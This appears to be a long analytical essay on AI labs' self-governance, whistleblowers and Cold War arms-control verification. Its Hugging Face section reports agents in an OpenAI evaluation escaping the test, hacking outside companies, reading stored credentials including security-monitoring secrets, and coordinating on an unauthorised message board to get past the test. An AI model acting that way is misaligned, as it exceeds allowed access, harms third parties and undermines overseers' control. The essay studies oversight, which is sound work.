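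A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so a company could score zero without having broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company that described its defences in full would help thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three criteria on protecting weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

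The scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption prevents anyone from detecting abuse material on its platforms. A company that had red-teamed its models for years earned the same point as one that started because of its promise, so the scores don't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour.

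The wording made some promises easy to keep. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind the frontier could sign without promising anything about the models it was building. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to each company's role, and suggest that companies report publicly within about six months on what they have done to meet each one.

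### Promises that companies can rewrite

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more ambitious promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework that said what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies set the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, as their deadline. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of AI coding tools, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025.

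Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul promise gave outsiders a document to check. But each company wrote its own document and could revise it.

In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a new framework that allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would change the overall level of risk. It promised to confirm before any change that it would not add meaningfully to the danger, and to announce the change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. Its leaders argued that stopping alone while less careful developers continued would not make the world safer. The company separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular reports on risk.

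Both companies announced their changes, and the reason they gave may well be correct. Joliot reasoned similarly in 1939, when he doubted that every physicist would keep to a pact on secrecy. But a pledge to stop is most valuable when a rival is close behind, because it is easy to keep otherwise, and the companies now treat that situation as an exception. If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

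Revisions also make compliance harder to judge. A company can comply with its framework only because it changed the framework before a difficult case arose. Outsiders can compare successive versions, much as they can compare a medical paper with the trial's registration, but they can't block a product the way a journal can reject a paper.

Later scorecards give the companies modest marks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. In July 2025 its best grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. These grades depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute has a strong view on the subject, having campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in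 2024 to 40 in 2025, though its researchers had also revised the questions.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the system was its own. Altman called the incident "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. The models left the test environment and attacked real companies. Fortune (2026) confirmed that they had also broken into the systems of another technology firm, Modal Labs.

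The incident was much larger than early accounts suggested. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. They concluded that roughly 700 agents, rather than one or two, had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they tried to find a way past the test.

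OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool the company used to monitor its security. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

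Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks taking comfort from this would be a mistake, because a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei also warns against treating the incident as one company's failure. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

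In the White House commitments of 2023, the companies promised to make their products safe before releasing them. The agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, so a company could have kept every promise about release and still caused the incident.

Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees recognised a danger but lacked the power to make the company act, so the failure reflected a lack of freedom as well as a lack of competence.

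OpenAI's conduct afterwards was more reassuring. It admitted responsibility within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, let outsiders investigate, and published details that embarrassed it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, with noted exceptions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. But Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly. OpenAI also chose the outside investigators, and it had still not disclosed everything, according to the headline of Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

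### OpenAI stops training twice

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. A longer list of changes followed this second failure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

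OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without any live connection to the internet and has its strongest models continually search for weaknesses in the barriers around them. Staff can halt a job through a central system that cuts off its output within 35 seconds. The company also requires a safety case, as well as a review when a model moves from research to staff use and another when it moves to public use.

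These rules are more specific than most of what companies promised in 2023. An inspector could time the 35 seconds or check for an internet connection. The rules also apply to models inside the company, where the July incident happened.

The two pauses are the best evidence so far that an AI company can stop voluntarily. OpenAI gave up training time while its competitors continued, so competition evidently does not rule out every pause. But both pauses were short, and the rest of the business kept running during the second. On 29 September, with its most capable models still on hold, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and announced a range of new products, including a personal assistant.

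### The White House Accord

On the same day in Washington, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six leaders were Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

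The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
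4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer is a direct response to the summer's incidents, and it closes one of the gaps in the 2023 commitments by covering training as well as deployment. The third gives outsiders a role in checking the controls themselves, and the fourth lets a safety team that disagrees with management take its findings elsewhere.

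The document quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) requires "robust internal controls", but none of the four layers sets a score or threshold for judging whether controls are robust. The auditors must report to a committee of the company's own board, which may improve decisions inside the company but does not give the public the evidence that Wang and colleagues found missing in 2023. The fourth layer also relies on a board overruling management, which OpenAI's board tried and failed to do in 2023.

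The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. An executive order from earlier in the year was also voluntary, letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agreed (Newsday, 2026).

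Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### Who decides when to stop

Defenders of self-governance can point to much in this record. The leading companies did much of what they promised in 2023, at least on paper. They disclosed failures that the public might never have heard about. OpenAI halted its most important work twice, though no law required it to, and then tightened its rules. It also learned from its mistakes faster than a legislature probably would have acted.

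Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks this gives the decisions to the wrong people. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published twelve days before the Accord, criticizes Amodei's plan for slowing AI development. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but argues that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's change to its own framework in February fits that prediction, but it also fits the company's explanation that it would achieve nothing by stopping alone.

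The objection also applies to OpenAI's pauses. The executives who had decided to run the tests also decided when to stop, when to resume and how much to tell the public. The bird flu researchers of 2012 had similar control over their own pause. Even if OpenAI's executives made every decision honestly, they were judging their own work with a great deal of money at stake.

Altman's behaviour is hard to interpret. He said OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is the kind of sacrifice Karpf faulted Amodei for not making. But the company was reportedly raising tens of billions of dollars privately at the time, so the delay may have been a small sacrifice.

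Karpf wants governments to enforce safety, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful that, unlike their voluntary promises, they could not revise. But government has conflicts of interest too. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, who then told the industry to police itself. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, so it suits a break-in at Hugging Face much better than a catastrophe.

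OpenAI was also under unusual pressure each time it paused. It had already attacked another firm's systems by accident, and much of the industry was demanding an explanation. Nobody has yet seen a leading AI company stop for long when only its own staff knew of the danger and a rival was about to overtake it.

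## What can researchers do when they distrust their own lab?

When only a company's own staff know of a danger, much depends on what they can do if their managers disagree. They can object inside the company, sign a public letter, tell an outsider or resign, but good will alone does not make them free to do so.

### Objecting inside the company

Researchers who object internally usually risk little at first, and the public learns nothing from their objections. Some researchers have had access to the people in charge. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, worked on an agreement among rival companies not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which he wrote with Korbak and Wang, says that he discussed the agreement with board members and top executives, and that staff could openly disagree about safety.

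Outsiders can rarely tell whether such access changes anything. A company has no reason to announce that it delayed a launch because a researcher objected, but the press tends to learn of ignored warnings after something goes wrong, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. The public record therefore probably understates how often internal objections succeed.

Researchers seem to have more say over a particular safeguard than over the pace of the whole company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who left the team in August 2026, describes colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped. He says they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, and fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

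### Signing a public letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

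A few weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused even though he believed the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice before the letter appeared, so the people who exposed it deserve the credit.

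Two letters in 2026 drew far more signatures. In February, Google and OpenAI staff urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing without human oversight. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* (2026) counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and reported that OpenAI signed its own military deal the day the letter went live. Altman said the contract respected both limits, but given the timing, the letter is very unlikely to have shaped it.

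The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison. They included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

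Employees risked little by signing this letter, since their bosses had signed it too. The signatories also asked little of the companies. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

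The letter did make a widely shared worry public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who worries about the pace may think that rivals' staff are less concerned. The letter made that harder to believe, and executives could no longer dismiss the worry as a fringe view. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed a "need" to slow AI development. But the letter appeared during the alarm over Hugging Face, so nobody can separate their effects.

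### Telling an outsider

An employee who gives an outsider specific evidence can reveal far more than a petition does, but at much greater personal risk. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

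Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigators. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

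The researchers tell a different story, and each describes a different case:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The joint letter says the company was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
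- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

All three also deny being the source of an article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest models, and say the leak undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

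Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, because describing a leaked secret would disclose it again. A company also needs to control the release of documents that might help a thief or a rival. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in how people see them.

Even if the three did break clear rules, their colleagues do not know which ones, and may avoid legitimate contact with outsiders to be safe. The researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Companies that admit outside evaluators need such rules anyway, to cover conversations between evaluators and staff.

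After an outside investigation that Korbak had helped with, OpenAI published its own technical report and later tightened its rules. But the company had permitted that disclosure. Given the record of the dismissals, a researcher has little reason to think that disclosure without permission would be safe.

### Resigning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Giving up the shares made him more credible, because he no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

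Coxon mainly offered a judgement about the race to build more powerful AI, not evidence of a hidden incident. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's staff evidently felt able to voice general alarm under their own names, but sharing a particular internal document would have been harder.

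The post announcing Coxon's resignation drew more than 115 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The New York City Council, which was considering its own AI bills, asked Coxon to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

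Earlier departures, such as Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever's and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024, drew less public response than Coxon's. Fortune (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by the time Coxon posted. If that is right, the public's response to a resignation is a poor measure of how serious the warning is.

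David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, knew more than Coxon about how a company decides that a model is safe to release. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care, and that AI companies needed to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

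Robinson also criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of learning from each release. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not address his objection, because a company can keep improving its safeguards and still fall behind if its models improve faster.

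Both men could at least say why they resigned, unlike Rotblat, whom the security officers at Los Alamos forbade to explain why he was leaving the bomb project. But there is no public evidence that either resignation made a company delay or cancel a model.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio thinks many more researchers should leave frontier AI companies. In October 2026 he addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns against motivated reasoning, which he says once let him continue work he loved. Bengio has a personal interest, since he invites readers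 to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

The argument for staying starts from a point Bengio concedes, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Korbak and colleagues call researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense" because they see risks before anyone else, and even after their dismissal they urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less inclined to object. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so their complaints are no longer heard inside it.

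The case for staying holds only if managers sometimes change a decision because a researcher objects, a replacement would object less, and the researcher's work does more to make the models safe than to help the company build them faster. The case for leaving holds only if the company would struggle to replace the people who go, or if they could do more good elsewhere. Outside groups need some access to the companies to make good use of former employees, whose knowledge soon goes out of date.

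These assumptions hold better for some jobs than for others. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure did not remove an internal check. Robinson wrote the reports from which the public learned about a model's risks, and a less careful successor could make them worse. Bengio's advice is therefore most persuasive for people who build the models and for safety staff who cannot name a decision they have changed, and least persuasive for someone with the authority to delay a launch.

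Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic to join METR, where he can use what he knows about AI companies to check them from outside. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible. But METR has a limited number of jobs, and the companies still largely control what it can see.

### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly filled this gap in January 2026. In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

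| | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws |
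| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, including the EU's AI Office; the public only in limited circumstances |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. An employee who reports such a risk needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and regularly inform directors.

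The act would have done little for most of the people in this section. Coxon trained models rather than managing their risks, so he probably would not have counted as a covered employee. He also spoke to the public, and the act's list of protected recipients includes neither the public nor METR. The act does not protect contractors. A separate California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, but not someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

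The EU protects more kinds of people and, in some cases, lets them go public. They may do so if they have already reported to an authority that failed to act in time, if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing. But the EU rules cover breaches of law, so a researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless may have no protection. The rules also offer little practical help to a researcher in San Francisco whose American employer decides to fire them.

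Researchers who speak out about their lab take a risk even when the law protects them well. A court can award them compensation years later, but other companies may still not want to hire someone they regard as a leaker.

### What insiders add to verification

Insiders can save an outside investigator a lot of time. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had only days at OpenAI's offices to make sense of tens of thousands of messages and files. An insider can tell an investigator which records exist, which test the team abandoned and who objected, and may also know of a problem that the investigator's checklist does not cover.

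An insider's warning still needs checking, because staff may misread a result, know only their own project or hold a grudge, and the public usually cannot tell. The general warnings that researchers can make most safely are also the hardest to verify, since no inspector can confirm that AI companies are "gambling". A claim that a company removed a particular failed test from a report would be easy to check, but the employee might have to break a confidentiality rule to make it.

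Silence from employees does not show that a lab is safe, either. They may keep quiet because they see no danger, because they fear dismissal, or because they are waiting for their shares. Benton therefore wants duties that apply whether or not anyone speaks up, including stricter rules for reporting incidents and near-misses, and independent assessments against minimum safety standards. Outsiders with regular access could also protect the people who speak to them, because they could confirm a problem from the company's records without revealing their source.

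## How did arms control let rivals check each other, and where did checking fail?

Governments have more experience than AI companies in opening secret work to outsiders. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted limits on the other's nuclear weapons, but neither believed the other's promises. On 8 December 1987, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. At the ceremony, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which Gorbachev said he repeated at every meeting (Reagan, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987).

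American negotiators had wanted inspections inside the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, as Harahan (1993) recounts in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspectors. Soviet leaders had usually refused because they thought inspectors would spy. Scientists did much of the early work on ways around this problem, starting with nuclear tests.

### Scientists as builders of verification

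In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project in 1944, helped organise the meeting and many later ones. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* explains that participants speak as individuals and not for their governments, which lets them try out ideas that an official could not. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits the meetings with "useful background roles" in several treaties. The meetings' influence is hard to measure because many of the scientists also advised their governments.

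A year later the governments brought scientists together officially. Fallout from atmospheric tests had frightened people in many countries, and both superpowers were discussing a test ban. The Soviet Union at first wanted to stop testing before anyone set up a monitoring system, but the United States wanted monitoring first because it thought a closed society could test in secret. President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, and the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 with scientists from eight countries.

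The experts agreed that most tests would be easy to detect. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris, and sound from an explosion at sea travels a very long way. But a deep underground test may give off only vibrations in the rock, and the experts knew little about these. They had data from just one such test, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The United States had set off that test, called Rainier, in Nevada in 1957, with a force of 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth that of the Hiroshima bomb.

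The number of monitoring stations needed worldwide depended on how small a test the experts wanted to catch. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, and expected them to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan.

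Inspectors would have to check the other 10% on site. Soviet experts put the number at about 20 events a year, and American experts at up to 100. The conference did not settle whether a country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

### How a seismometer tells an explosion from an earthquake

A seismometer records ground movement. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, called the P wave, lifts the ground at every station that records it. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This squeezes the surrounding rock in some directions and stretches it in others, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement at even one station therefore points to an earthquake.

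The experts of 1958 relied on this "first motion" test, but anyone who swapped a few wires in the instrument could make an upward movement look like a downward one. Western scientists therefore refused to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

Seismologists later added other tests, which *Identifying Seismic Events* describes. Many earthquakes start more than 10 kilometres down, but nobody had set off a nuclear explosion deeper than about 2.5 kilometres. Analysts can therefore call an event an earthquake if they are confident it was deeper than 15 kilometres. They can also compare the waves that travel along the earth's surface with the P wave. A slipping fault shakes a large volume of rock sideways, which produces strong, slow surface waves. An explosion is more compact, and its surface waves are weak compared with its P wave. Bowers and Selby (2009) still listed this comparison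 among the four main methods.

All these methods work less well on small explosions. About 183 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred on Soviet land each year, compared with about 4,000 of magnitude 2.5 or more. Mining companies also set off chemical explosions, whose signals are much like those of a small nuclear test. A government could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that a ten-kiloton bomb looked like 100 tons of mining explosive. No network can identify every event, so negotiators have to decide how small a test they are prepared to miss.

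### Two readings of the same data

American seismologists concluded from further US underground tests in October 1958 that small tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had believed. Scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain met again late in 1959 to discuss the new data. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows that the Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over the instruments, the statistics and the theory.

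They even fitted different formulas to the relation between an explosion's yield in kilotons (Y) and its seismic magnitude (M):

- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A one-kiloton test would have a seismic magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, and the gap widens as the tests get smaller. This difference matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. By the American estimate, monitors would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from among 25,000 earthquakes a year that were at least as strong. The Soviet scientists estimated 7,400, and later 3,000.

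The Soviet team got its result partly by leaving out readings it considered unreliable. John Tukey, an American statistician, said other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way". Heart researchers had a similar freedom before trial registration. But the American interpretation was convenient too, since the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a ban.

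Hans Bethe, an American physicist, wanted a test ban, but he defended the theory that testing in a large cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which made a ban look much harder to verify. Barth describes no Soviet scientist who argued against his own side in this way, which would have been far riskier in the Soviet Union.

By 1962 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three. At a Pugwash conference in London that year, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using "black boxes", sealed automatic stations that would record vibrations without foreign staff. The Soviet government took up the idea and offered three sites, but the Americans wanted at least seven and would not give up inspections in return.

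In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could watch for these with its own instruments, so the treaty did not mention verification. British Pugwash (2025) credits the London meeting with influencing the treaty, but the treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required the boxes.

Richards and Zavales think the doubts about seismology were largely mistaken. Later data showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100, so there were fewer false alarms to investigate. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963. Over the next three decades countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

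Demanding too much verification may have prevented a complete test ban, but the Senate would probably have rejected one even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections. Some opponents simply wanted to keep testing, and the technical doubts gave them a respectable reason to oppose a ban. Scientists can estimate how many secret tests a monitoring network would miss, but Richards and Zavales point out that how many misses are acceptable is a political question.

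### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to show that verification was possible.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Researchers from three American universities had the first one running in Kazakhstan by 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Soviet leadership formally backed the agreement that same day, in a decision headed *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the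 first year and planned to put permanent instruments down boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect an explosion of a few tons at the test site.

The American government was less welcoming, and would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations near the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its method for measuring explosions. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes this condition as an attempt to force the Soviet side to accept the administration's priorities. The NRDC went ahead without the visits.

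The project could not have enforced a ban, because the Soviet government could have the monitors switched off before a test. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported that in February 1987, when the Soviet Union was about to resume testing, officials told the Americans in Kazakhstan to turn off their equipment for at least three days. But the stations showed that the Soviet government would tolerate foreign instruments close to one of its most secret sites, which many Americans had thought impossible.

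Amramina and Pilipenko go further in a later Russian history, *Советско-американский проект*, crediting the project with restarting the official talks on testing, helped by the finding that the United States had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on test size. Other things were changing under Gorbachev, so the scientists probably deserve only part of the credit. In 1990 the two governments agreed to let each other monitor large tests with seismometers and on-site inspectors.

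A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests eventually created the worldwide network of stations that the experts had imagined in 1958. The treaty has still not come into force, but the stations are working, and in 2006 they detected North Korea's first test, an explosion of less than one kiloton.

### The INF Treaty step by step

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Verification began with each government telling the other how many of these missiles and launchers it had, where it kept them and what their dimensions were. The Soviet Union listed 130 sites and the United States 31. A banned missile found anywhere else would then be evidence of cheating.

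From 1 July 1988, teams of ten inspectors had 60 days to compare the lists with what was there. In these "baseline" inspections the Americans made 114 visits and the Soviets 31, and together they recorded 7,681 items, according to a chapter of Harahan's history published online by the Federation of American Scientists. One American team measured a randomly chosen missile of each Soviet type, and later teams used the measurements to recognise others of the same type.

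Most of the equipment was simple, such as tape measures, scales and Polaroid cameras. Inspectors could not take photographs themselves. If they and their hosts could not settle a question, a member of the host's escort team took two pictures with the inspectors' camera, one for each government. This let the host control what was photographed while giving both governments the same evidence. A joint commission in Geneva could then take up the dispute.

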